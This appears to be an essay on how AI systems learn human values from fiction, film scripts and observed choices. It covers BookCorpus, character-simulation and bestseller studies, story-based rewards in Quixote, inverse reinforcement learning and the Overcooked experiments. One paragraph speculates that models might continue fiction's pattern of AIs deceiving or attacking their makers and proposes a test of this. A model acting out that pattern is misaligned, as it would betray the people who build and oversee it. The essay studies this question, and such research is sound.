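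### How novels became training text

Language models have been trained on novels since the first GPT. OpenAI trained that model in 2018 on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, many of them romance or fantasy (Roland and So, 2026, *Generative AI & Fictionality*). Google then combined BookCorpus with Wikipedia to train BERT. Researchers liked BookCorpus partly because its texts were complete, with the sentences in order. Later collections were much larger. Meta used roughly 170,000 books for its first Llama model, and about a third of them were fiction.

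Developers have taken legal risks to get books. Elkins quotes an internal exchange at Meta, made public in a lawsuit, that described books as "actually more important than web data" for training. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies of nearly half a million works, though the settlement was still awaiting final approval in July 2026. As Elkins points out, these cases show that developers valued books in general, but not that they found novels more useful than non-fiction.

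Roland and So tested the effect of novels by comparing two versions of BERT, one trained on Wikipedia alone and one also trained on the novels in BookCorpus. They found that the novels most affected how the model generated characters, meaning plausible people who do not exist. Researchers use much the same ability when they ask a language model to answer as an invented survey respondent. But BERT is very small and old by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is in newer models.

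### A survey of film characters

In *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) surveyed film characters as if they were people. They selected 734 lead characters, 484 played by men and 250 by women, from the scripts of 160 American films released between 1990 and 2019. For each character they collected every line of dialogue and every scene description that mentioned the character, and stored them in the memory of a generative agent. A language model then read this material in the roles of a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist, and in each role wrote five observations about the character, for example that the character exercises authority in male-dominated settings.

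GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, received these 15 observations along with the character's name, age and time period. It then predicted how far the character would agree with three statements from the World Values Survey, an international programme that has polled national samples since 1981. All three statements favour men, and female characters rejected each of them more strongly than male characters did. The gap between the sexes was wider among the characters than among real Americans. The characters' average answers also changed more from decade to decade than those of real Americans, though in no consistent direction.

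The characters' averages also differed from those of real people:

| Statement | Characters' average minus real average |
|---|---|
| Men make better political leaders than women | −0.77 |
| A university education is more important for a boy | −1.21 |
| Men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | +1.57 |

A negative number means the characters were more egalitarian. They therefore seem more progressive than the American public on leadership and education, but much less so on jobs.

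Chi and colleagues conclude that films sharpen the contrast between men and women before any language model learns from them. They attribute this to heroes expressing values that the audience admires and villains expressing values that are presented as wrong. But this alone would only make characters' views more varied overall. It would widen the gap between men and women if female characters expressed the admired views on gender more often than male characters did, and Chi and colleagues do not compare heroes with villains.

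### Scripts, model and questionnaire

Chi and colleagues did not state the characters' gender in the prompt, and they infer that the differences emerged from how characters behave. But most first names indicate gender, and the observations may well have contained "he" or "she". A name alone can change a model's answers, as the tests of silicon samples showed. A famous character's name might also identify the film, so the model could draw on reviews and plot summaries. Researchers could test this by swapping the names of male and female characters and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

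The wide gap may also come from GPT-5-mini's assumptions about men and women. The prompt told the model to first describe the kind of person who would choose each answer, which encourages answers based on types of people. In the inkblot study, models exaggerated group differences most when they had to predict what members of a group would say. Post-training could separately make the characters' answers more egalitarian than the scripts justify. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect both the scripts and the model's assumptions, and they suggest a control in which the model gets only the basic facts about each character. If the gap were just as wide without the scripts, it would not be evidence about films.

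Another problem is that characters in the same film share a writer and a subject, so their answers are not independent. There were about 4.6 characters per film. The usual correction multiplies the variance of an average by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of characters per film and ρ is the correlation between their answers. In the worst case, ρ is 1 and the variance is 4.6 times as large. The paper's test statistics, which divide a difference by its uncertainty, would then shrink by a factor of √4.6, or about 2.1. The smallest of the three would fall from 11.2 to 5.2, still well above the usual threshold of about 2. So the male and female agents really did answer differently, whatever the reason.

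The changes between decades are much less certain. The 250 female characters average about 83 per decade. If their answers have a standard deviation of one point, chance alone could move the average by up to 0.3 points between two decades, compared with 0.09 points in a survey of 1,000 women per decade. Film characters would therefore seem to change more than real people even if the true changes were the same size.

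The differences in the table depend on whether the agents and the survey respondents used the same response scales. Chi and colleagues write that respondents answered all three questions on five-point scales. Anyone relying on the averages should check this against the questionnaire for each wave of the survey, because averages from scales of different lengths are not comparable. Answers spread evenly over three options average 2, and over five they average 3, so averages can differ by a full point even when opinions are the same. A shorter scale would also make the real gap between men and women look narrower than the simulated one.

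The result for jobs is a reason to check whether the scales match. It is the largest of the three and points the opposite way from the other two, although a person who rejects one of these statements would probably reject the others. A difference in the length or direction of the scales could produce such a reversal, much as unlabelled scales did when models simulated European survey respondents. If the scales do match, the reversal would be a puzzle about how films portray work.

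### Bestsellers from seven decades

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, looked for changes in values over a longer period. They collected 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s, with between 64 and 97 per decade, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each of three language models on every decade's books. Each copy then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is..." 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the gender, race, religion or sexual orientation they mentioned. These are some of the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

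| Completions in which | 1950s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the chief executive is a woman | 8% | 4% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| a woman is engaged to another woman | 2% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| a Muslim defaced a monument | 22% | 36% | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| the mathematician is Black | 28% | 22% | 28% | 14% | 6% |

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that third-wave feminism may explain the rise in female chief executives in the 1990s, and that attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may explain the rise in Muslim vandals in the 2000s. But each decade has only 50 completions, so a single completion counts for two percentage points. The number of completions with a female chief executive rose from two to six in the 1990s. The number with a Muslim vandal rose by six in the 2000s, to only one more than in the 1980s.

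The changes over the whole period are more convincing, particularly because the paper reports similar trends in the other two models. But the number of completions with a female chief executive rose only from four to eleven, a difference that chance could just about explain.

The row on mathematicians is hard to believe as a description of the novels. In the 1950s model, half of the completions mentioned the mathematician's race, and more than half of those described a Black mathematician. The novelists were predominantly white, and American bestsellers of the 1950s are very unlikely to have portrayed mathematicians this way. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the later decline to the under-representation of Black scientists in contemporary literature, but this does not explain why the 1950s figure was so high.

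Such results may come from the models' earlier training. The term "CEO" never appears in the 1950s novels, so the 1950s model could not have learned about chief executives from passages that use it. It must have combined something from the novels with what Llama had already learned from modern text. Madhusudan and colleagues count this as an advantage over older word-count methods, which give no answer when a word is missing. It is also a form of leakage, because a researcher can't tell how much of the answer reflects the 1950s.

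They argue that the books are mainly responsible, because three different models gave similar answers after fine-tuning. For example, between 69% and 73% of the nurses were women in all three. But a model trained on ordinary web text would probably also describe most nurses as women, so this similarity could come from what the models had in common before fine-tuning. A better control would be to fine-tune the models on seven random groups of the novels, with the decades mixed together. The differences between the groups would show how much variation to expect without historical change.

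### When model stories depart from human ones

A model's stories can differ greatly from those that people write. Pohl, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment in which the researcher Nina Beguš asked people and language models for short stories about someone who falls in love with an artificial human. She collected 250 stories from people and 80 from models. A quarter of the stories by models that were newer at the time, such as GPT-4, had same-sex love interests, compared with 7% of the human stories. Earlier versions of ChatGPT had not indicated the characters' gender.

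Beguš concludes that developers' choices in aligning a model with particular values can override the values in its training data. This is plausible, since GPT-4 had presumably learned from many more conventional love stories than unconventional ones. But the newer models also had different training text, and the experiment did not compare the same model before and after post-training. Binz and colleagues later made that comparison using psychology experiments. The percentages are also based on few stories: a quarter of the newer models' stories is at most 20, and the 7% is about 18.

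The models' stories were also much more alike than the human ones, and Beguš found that they lacked tension. Elkins describes a larger study with a similar result. GPT-4o mini wrote 11,800 stories set in many countries, and in most of them the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. Elkins also cites a study in which language models' stories were more uniformly positive than human ones and had less narrative tension.

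Elkins suggests that safety training discourages conflict, and that training models to follow instructions rewards literal responses over adventurous ones. She presents both as hypotheses, because the studies used default settings and short, generic prompts. In her own group's experiments, the same model wrote very different fiction depending on how researchers prompted and worked with it.

These findings suggest that a post-trained model's stories can fail to show features of the fiction it was trained on. A researcher who counted the quarrels in GPT-4o mini's stories would learn little about how much people quarrel in novels, and even less about how much they do in real life.

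### Turning stories into rewards

In 2016, when language models could not yet follow instructions, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed a way for software agents to learn values from stories. A programmer cannot list everything an agent should avoid, but their paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, suggests that a program able to understand stories could learn values that a culture holds but does not state.

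Their system, Quixote, used *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually comes to prefer those that earn more points. Quixote got the points from stories in four steps:

1. People write short accounts of the same situation in plain language, such as a visit to a restaurant.
2. A program groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as "orders food", and discards sentences that fit into no group.
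3. It compares the events in pairs to build a *plot graph*. If the stories show that one event has to come before another, the graph contains an arrow between them. If two events never occur in the same story, the graph marks them as alternatives.
4. It lists every sequence of events that the graph allows. The agent earns points whenever it performs an event that continues one of these sequences.

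In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested the last step on an errand. An agent has to bring home medicine, preferably a strong drug that requires a prescription. It can see a doctor, withdraw money at the bank and pay at the pharmacy, or it can steal what it needs. An agent whose only goal is to get the strong drug will steal it, because that takes the fewest steps.

The stories change which option earns the most. An event is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain it, and any other step costs one point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest errand takes 33 steps. Eight of them are story events, five of which occur in every story and the other three in 60%, 60% and 40% of stories. These events earn

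10 × (5 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 66 points

The agent loses 25 points for the other 25 steps, for a total of 41. Theft takes only 13 steps, but the agent departs from the story as soon as it skips the bank. It earns 10 points for leaving the house and loses 12 for the remaining steps, for a total of −2. The table compares these totals with those of an agent that gets 50 points for bringing home the drug and loses one point per step.

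| | Theft | Honest errand |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the drug alone | 37 | 17 |
| Points from stories | −2 | 41 |

In the experiment, the agent learned to go to the clinic, the bank and the pharmacy, and then home. Each examination had a 25% chance of failing to produce a prescription. If the first failed, the agent went to a second doctor, and if that failed too, it bought a weaker drug that needed no prescription.

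This shows that the scoring works, but not that stories can supply the values. Harrison and Riedl built the pharmacy graph by hand and left out theft, which is why the agent avoided it.

*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used stories by real people, but the stories were about a bank robbery. When the robber earned points only for leaving with the money, he opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with anyone. When the points came from the stories, the aim was for him to rob the bank the way people had described. According to a Georgia Tech press release, the paper's system, Quixote, rewards an agent for acting like the protagonist of a story, who in this case is a bank robber.

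The plot graph records how people expect a situation to unfold. This overlaps with what they think is right for a trip to the pharmacy, but not for a robbery. The points don't separate morality from custom either. The agent loses one point for stealing, the same as for a step in the wrong direction, and avoids stealing only because it would miss the points for later events. If it could steal a chocolate bar while waiting to pay, without interrupting the story, it would lose only one point.

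### What stories leave unsaid

Harrison and Riedl note that people skip steps that seem too obvious to mention. This is another case of reporting bias, and it directly changes the agent's behaviour because the points for an event depend on how many people mention it. Suppose only 30% of storytellers mention queueing at the pharmacy. Joining the queue earns three points, and every turn spent waiting costs one. If the wait is longer than three turns, an agent that can push to the front will score higher by doing so, even though everyone who left the queue out of their story may have taken queueing for granted.

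Other details were lost when Quixote matched stories to the agent's available actions, because it removed any event that did not resemble one of them closely enough. When Harrison and Riedl raised the required similarity from 0.6 to 0.8 in the robbery scenario, the number of acceptable plots fell from 2,936 to 3. A norm that many people had written about could disappear if the simulated world had no action similar enough to it.

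*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) objects that stories may lack the detail needed for complex behaviour such as driving. A storyteller writes that someone drove to work without saying how much room they left for a cyclist. Quixote let the agent find its own way from one event to the next, which works well for finding a route through a building but badly where unstated rules apply between events, as they do on a road.

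Modern language models learn from much more text, some of which explains how to overtake a cyclist. They can also recognise many rules that a story only implies. But more stories of the same kind would not solve the problem for a system that treats frequent events as important.

### Whose norms stories carry

The 2016 proposal refers to the values of the culture a story comes from, but the people who write the stories may not represent that culture. Harrison and Riedl collected their robbery stories on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Published novels go through more selection than these stories did. In the bestseller study, most authors were white and men outnumbered women, though by less in recent decades.

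The later *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a feature in an American children's magazine about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. Because the stories clearly label which behaviour is good, a program can learn which boy to imitate, which avoids the problem with the bank robber. But the labels come from one publisher's idea of how American children should behave, and someone from another culture might disagree about when to speak to an adult or whether to finish a meal.

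*Story Shaping* (2023) lets whoever sets the task choose the story. The agent rewards itself for encountering objects and places from the story or performing the same actions, so the story guides how it does the task as well as whether it finishes. The source of the norms is easier to identify because someone can read the story and object to it, whereas nobody can read and judge all the thousands of novels a language model was trained on. But a story that someone picked to produce a certain behaviour is evidence of that person's preferences, not of a whole society's.

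### Why plots favour conflict

Mar and Oatley cite a survey of stories from around the world in which the two most common themes were love and conflict with others. Plots need obstacles, and few people would read a novel about an uneventful trip to the pharmacy. If 2% of such trips involve a quarrel, and writers are 50 times as likely to write about those trips as about the others, about half of the pharmacy scenes in fiction will contain a quarrel. Stories written on request overrepresent conflict less, because their writers are describing an ordinary errand rather than trying to hold a reader's attention.

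Fiction contains more conflict than real life, which makes it a poor guide to how often things happen, but it could still be a good guide to what people think of them. Detective novels contain far more murders than real life does, yet almost all of them present murder as wrong, on the assumption that readers will agree. Fictional conflicts may even reveal what people value in situations that rarely arise when everything goes well, such as deciding whether to report a brother to the police.

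People do not judge fictional acts as they judge real ones. An audience can hope that charming thieves in a film will escape with the money and still want the police to catch real thieves. A model trained to treat happy endings as signs of approval would classify clever thefts from casinos as acceptable. To use stories as evidence of values, researchers need to ask audiences how they understood them. Chi and colleagues compared characters with the general public, but they could also have asked viewers of the same films which characters they agreed with.

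A more recent concern is that novels and films contain many computers that deceive or attack their makers, and a language model told that it is an AI might continue that pattern, just as it can continue a film character's lines. In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) suggest more generally that roles such as hero and antagonist reappear in models' output, but they concede that post-training makes the cause hard to identify. Researchers could test the effect of AI fiction directly by following Roland and So's design with BERT. They would pretrain two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories about AI, then compare how the models behave when told that they are AIs.

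## Inferring values from people assumed to be rational

Harrison and Riedl's agents earned points for acting as people do in stories. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead tries to work out the points from people's real choices. An observer assumes that a person is trying to get what they value, and calculates which values would best explain that person's choices. Economists estimate preferences in a similar way, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two methods.

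An observer can infer people's values from their choices without interviews or archives, but only by assuming something about how people choose, because a choice is evidence of a value only if the link between them is known. The usual assumption is that people choose rationally apart from random mistakes, which is an idealisation.

### The noisy-rational rule

Under the *noisy-rational* rule, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to

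exp(β*R*)

where *R* is the option's value to the person and β is how reliably the person picks what they value. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. The larger β is, the more consistently the person picks the most valuable option. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick what they value least. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe rationality with some allowance for randomness as a common assumption in systems that interact with people.

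Suppose someone takes cake over salad 73% of the time. With two options, the rule becomes

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of cake − value of salad)))

This equals 73% whenever β times the difference in value is 1, which leaves many possibilities:

| β | Value of cake minus value of salad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the person values salad more and keeps choosing against it. All three rows fit the choices equally well, and watching a thousand more choices would only confirm the 73%.

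The difference between the first two rows doesn't matter if β is the same in every situation, because doubling all of a person's values changes neither their ranking nor any trade-off between them. But people choose more reliably in some situations than in others. Suppose the same person picks the better of two pensions 60% of the time. If β is 1, the better pension is worth only 0.4 more than the other, so the choice of pension seems to matter less than the choice of dessert. But if pensions are confusing and β is really 0.1 for them, the difference is 4, which is four times the difference between cake and salad.

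### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The rule treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider a woman who does not foresee that she will want to stop at a doughnut shop once she is near it. Her behaviour fits *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a short delay greatly reduces a reward's appeal and each further delay reduces it by less.

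In an example with invented numbers, a woman values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a café at 10, and she discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the delay in minutes. When the doughnut is 10 minutes away and the meal 13, their discounted values are 6/11 = 0.55 and 10/14 = 0.71, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 6 and the meal's, still three minutes away, is 10/4 = 2.5, so she stops for a doughnut. If this happens every day, an observer who assumes her mistakes are random will become more and more confident that she values doughnuts more.

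Evans and colleagues instead infer a person's values together with such biases and any false beliefs, which lets their observer use more of the evidence. For instance, if the woman had walked past a nearer doughnut shop, a change of mind on the way would explain her route better than a plan to buy a doughnut.

Values can sometimes be inferred correctly even when the assumption about how people choose is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the noisy-rational rule tolerates several kinds of error in that assumption, unlike the stricter rule that people always choose the best option, which tolerates none. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises two less encouraging results. The noisy-rational rule reliably identifies the best action only if people take that action more often than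 any other, which the woman at the doughnut shop does not. When actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, a tiny error in the model of choice can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred values.

### Why choices cannot settle what someone values

A more general problem would remain even if an observer knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, says how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner*, *p*, turns these values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An explanation fits if

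*p*(*R*) = π

where π is the person's complete behaviour. Their theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the values and simply produce π.

Take someone who always chooses cake over salad. These explanations all fit:

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake more than salad | Picks what they value most |
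| Salad more than cake | Picks what they value least |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed routine |
| Doing exactly what they in fact do | Picks what they value most |

Someone who wants to help this person should bring cake if the first row is right and salad if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show how badly a helper could do without further assumptions. Whatever the helper does, some possible reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

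Even perfect predictions of behaviour would not solve this problem. If Centaur, the model trained on laboratory choices, one day predicted every choice a person makes, every row of the table would still fit those choices.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a full explanation needs only one more short step to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The explanation "values nothing and follows this routine" consists of little more than that shortest program, so it is close to the shortest explanation possible, as is the one in the table's last row.

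Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. A programmer can get the opposite explanation by putting a minus sign in front of every value and having the planner look for the worst option instead of the best, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The exact lengths depend on the programming language, and the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a language designed for that purpose. But the designer would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

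Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that an explanation people would accept is considerably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify the form and strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even in the same person from one occasion to another.

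This part of the argument is open to doubt. A sensible explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce such complicated behaviour. For example, the shortest description of how the planets move probably contains laws and starting positions, even though someone could list the movements and call the list a law. If people's brains keep values and planning separate, the shortest program for their behaviour might do so too. Nobody knows whether brains do this, and the opposite explanation would still be about as short.

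### Assumptions and evidence that could help

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as choosing well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and point out that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

Even a weak assumption can rule out a lot. If people do better than chance at getting what they value when the options are plain and familiar, then β is positive for the choice between cake and salad, and the person who takes cake 73% of the time prefers it. But we can't infer from this assumption how large β is, or whether it is still positive when the person chooses a pension.

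What people say about their choices is also useful evidence. If someone eats cake but says every evening that they wish they had eaten the salad, an observer has reason to doubt that they prefer cake. But speaking is also behaviour, and a planner that could make people eat cake they don't want could just as easily make them say things they don't mean. Using this evidence therefore requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say.

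Evidence about how someone reached a decision can distinguish between explanations that predict the same choice. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably has worse cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has better cards. If an observer could see that she had considered only the cards, the first explanation would be more plausible. An observer can get such evidence about a computer program by reading its code, but for a person they would need to know what the activity in the brain represents, which is itself a hard problem.

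### Learning how people choose

Researchers can learn more about people's mistakes from tasks whose goal is already known. If people care only about the money, and 73% of the time they pick the option that pays £1 more, β is 1 per pound. An observer can then use this β to interpret choices between options of unknown value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares estimating β first with setting it to 1, using simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and optimism.

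A single number can't describe every bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a program on pairs of known reward functions and the behaviour they led to, so that it learned to predict behaviour, including its biases, from values. Given new behaviour, the program then searched for the values that would have produced it. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a program to go straight from behaviour to values. They reported near-perfect results on the earlier study's test and good results on simulated robot tasks, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

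These methods do not contradict the theorem, because they use known goals as well as behaviour. They also require people to behave in the new situation as they did in the training examples. Researchers can largely set people's goals in a laboratory by paying them for points, but people may make different mistakes when they choose a partner or a career, and no researcher knows the right answer to those choices.

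An observer who knows how someone errs can even learn what they value from their errors. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the observer can't infer their preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

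People also get better at choosing, so their early choices may not show what they want. A chess beginner who loses a queen, for example, did not want to lose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the values of someone who is still learning to act on them. It proves that some methods are guaranteed to work under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

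An observer who can intervene learns more than one who only watches, at least about some biases. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyse people who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose half the meals at a restaurant are good, and a customer recognises every good meal but also remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. To this customer, the share of good meals seems to be

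0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70%

The customer will return exactly as often as an unbiased person would return to a restaurant where 70% of meals really are good, so we can't distinguish the two, however many visits we record.

*Confirmation bias* is different because it depends on what a person already believes. The better a customer expects the food to be, the more easily they overlook a bad meal. An observer can test for this bias by arranging a run of bad meals. If the run is long enough, an unbiased customer stops coming, while a biased customer with a high enough opinion of the restaurant keeps returning. The test can't detect the bias of a customer who overlooks some good meals but recognises every bad one, since bad meals affect that person normally. The proof concerns idealised learners, and applying the test to real people would mean deliberately making things go wrong for them.

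### The Overcooked experiments

Assuming too much rationality can also spoil cooperation, even when both partners want the same thing. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. The goal was known, so the experiment tested only the software agents' expectations about how people act.

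Agents had become very good at competitive games by playing against copies of themselves. In these games, wrongly expecting an opponent to play well does little harm, because the opponent's mistakes help the agent. Carroll and colleagues compare two small games. In the competitive game, an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, an agent expects to earn 8 points with a competent partner, but both get 1 when the partner blunders.

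The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first trained with copies of itself and the second with a changing population of other agents, so neither trained with anything like a human player. The third trained with a model of human play. To build this model, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a program to imitate the players' moves.

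Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some cases, a person playing with this agent also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

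The two kinds of agent trained without human play were inflexible. In one kitchen, the agent trained with copies of itself used only one of two pots and stood waiting for soup from it while its human partner filled the other. In another, both kinds acted as if everyone would walk round the room in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The advantage was smaller with real people than in the simulated tests, where a second imitation of human play, built from other recordings, took the human role. The researchers suggest that real people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the imitation could not do. A poor model of people could also do harm, as when a planning program that relied on one imitation got stuck in loops when paired with the other.

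Better expectations about people may not fully explain the result. The imitation of human play was erratic, so training with it may also have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training with a varied population had not helped, but they did not rule it out.

Overcooked has since become a standard test of cooperation with people, and later researchers have tried making the simulated partners more varied. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows why a range of skilled partners may not be enough. In a version of the game with tomatoes, a person might dislike onions and cook only tomato soup. An agent whose partners in training differed only in how they pursued the highest score still added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper therefore recommends simulating partners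 with different preferences as well as different strategies.

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one of the original kitchens. Only the paper's own agent, CoMeDi, which trained on several ways of dividing the work, scored higher than an expert human partner. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.045).

The 2019 imitations are still used as stand-ins for people, for example in *BCR-DRL* (2024). They came from a small number of games and do not adapt to their partner, so an agent's high score with them is weak evidence that it will work well with someone who does adapt.

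### What language models expect of people

A language model learns its expectations of people mostly from text. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested these expectations with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. At least 15 people had responded to each choice. The researchers asked five language models to predict what a person would choose, then compared the predictions with people's choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble that pays more on average.

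| Model, reasoning step by step | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the simple rule. The paper's error figures imply that GPT-4o predicted the better-paying gamble about 97% of the time, while most people chose it in about 74% of cases. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the rule, but they also matched people's choices less well, with a correlation of 0.48. The models gave similar results when told to make the choice themselves. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

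"Rational" here means only choosing the option with the highest average winnings. A person who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 gives up $1 on average. They may have misjudged the odds, or they may dislike risk, in which case the choice suits them. As with cake and salad, the choice alone doesn't show which. So the experiment shows that the models overestimated how closely people's choices follow average winnings, whether or not people were making mistakes.

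A second task tested how the models infer preferences from choices. In an earlier psychology experiment, people had ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a certain sweet. For example, someone who takes one orange sweet instead of a red and a green one together probably likes orange a lot. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes rational choice. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's when it reasoned step by step, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

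The models therefore resembled people more in how they interpret others' choices than in how they choose. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because editing removes mistakes and faulty reasoning from much of the text that models learn from. The study did not ask people to predict others' choices between the gambles, so it cannot show whether they would have done better than the models. Earlier research found that people also expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are.

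A language model is therefore only partly reliable as a source of the normative assumptions that cannot be inferred from choices alone. It may interpret a choice much as another person would, which is useful when people choose well. But when people make a systematic error, the model, like another person, may treat the error as a preference.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Evidence on newer models mostly concerns their own choices, or their answers when playing a participant, rather than their predictions about people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave many models a large set of experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more humanlike answers in tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. If the same holds for their predictions about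 people, newer models may have become better at anticipating how people feel about risk but still underestimate how often people misjudge probabilities.

Other studies found a mixture of human and non-human behaviour. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models replaced human participants in experiments on ordering stock and forecasting demand. The models reproduced the direction of human biases, such as overreacting to recent changes when demand is stable, but their decisions were on average closer to optimal. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the models it tested distorted probabilities more than people did. Some were more risk-averse than people, and others were more risk-seeking.

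People and models also differ in how random their choices are. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a simple formula with four adjustable numbers to the risky choices of both. The formula almost perfectly described the choices of models trained to reason, but it described people's choices less well, with a correlation somewhat above 0.75. Under the noisy-rational rule, such a model behaves like someone with a very high β, so replacing people with it would remove much of the inconsistency that the rule was meant to allow for.

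## What a fully informed person would value

An observer who assumes that people choose well will misread the values of anyone who chooses badly. Some philosophers instead use an ideal chooser as a standard. They hold that what is good for a person, or morally right, is what a fully informed person would want or approve of. They don't claim that anyone is fully informed, so experiments showing that people are ignorant or inconsistent don't count against their theories.

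The theories can still go wrong in two ways. Someone applying one may misjudge what a particular person would want with full information. Even if they get this right, the actual person may have no good reason to care about the answer.

### Firth, Brandt and Railton

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth argues that an act is wrong if any *ideal observer* would disapprove of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, including how the act feels to everyone it affects. The observer has no personal stake in the matter, has no feelings towards particular people and reacts consistently, but is otherwise a normal human being. No such observer has to exist, because the claim is only about how one would react.

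Firth's definition gives clear answers only if all ideal observers react alike. Richard Brandt pointed out in 1955 that normal people differ in temperament, and that two of them might still disagree after learning every fact. If they disagreed about an act, it would be neither right nor wrong by this definition.

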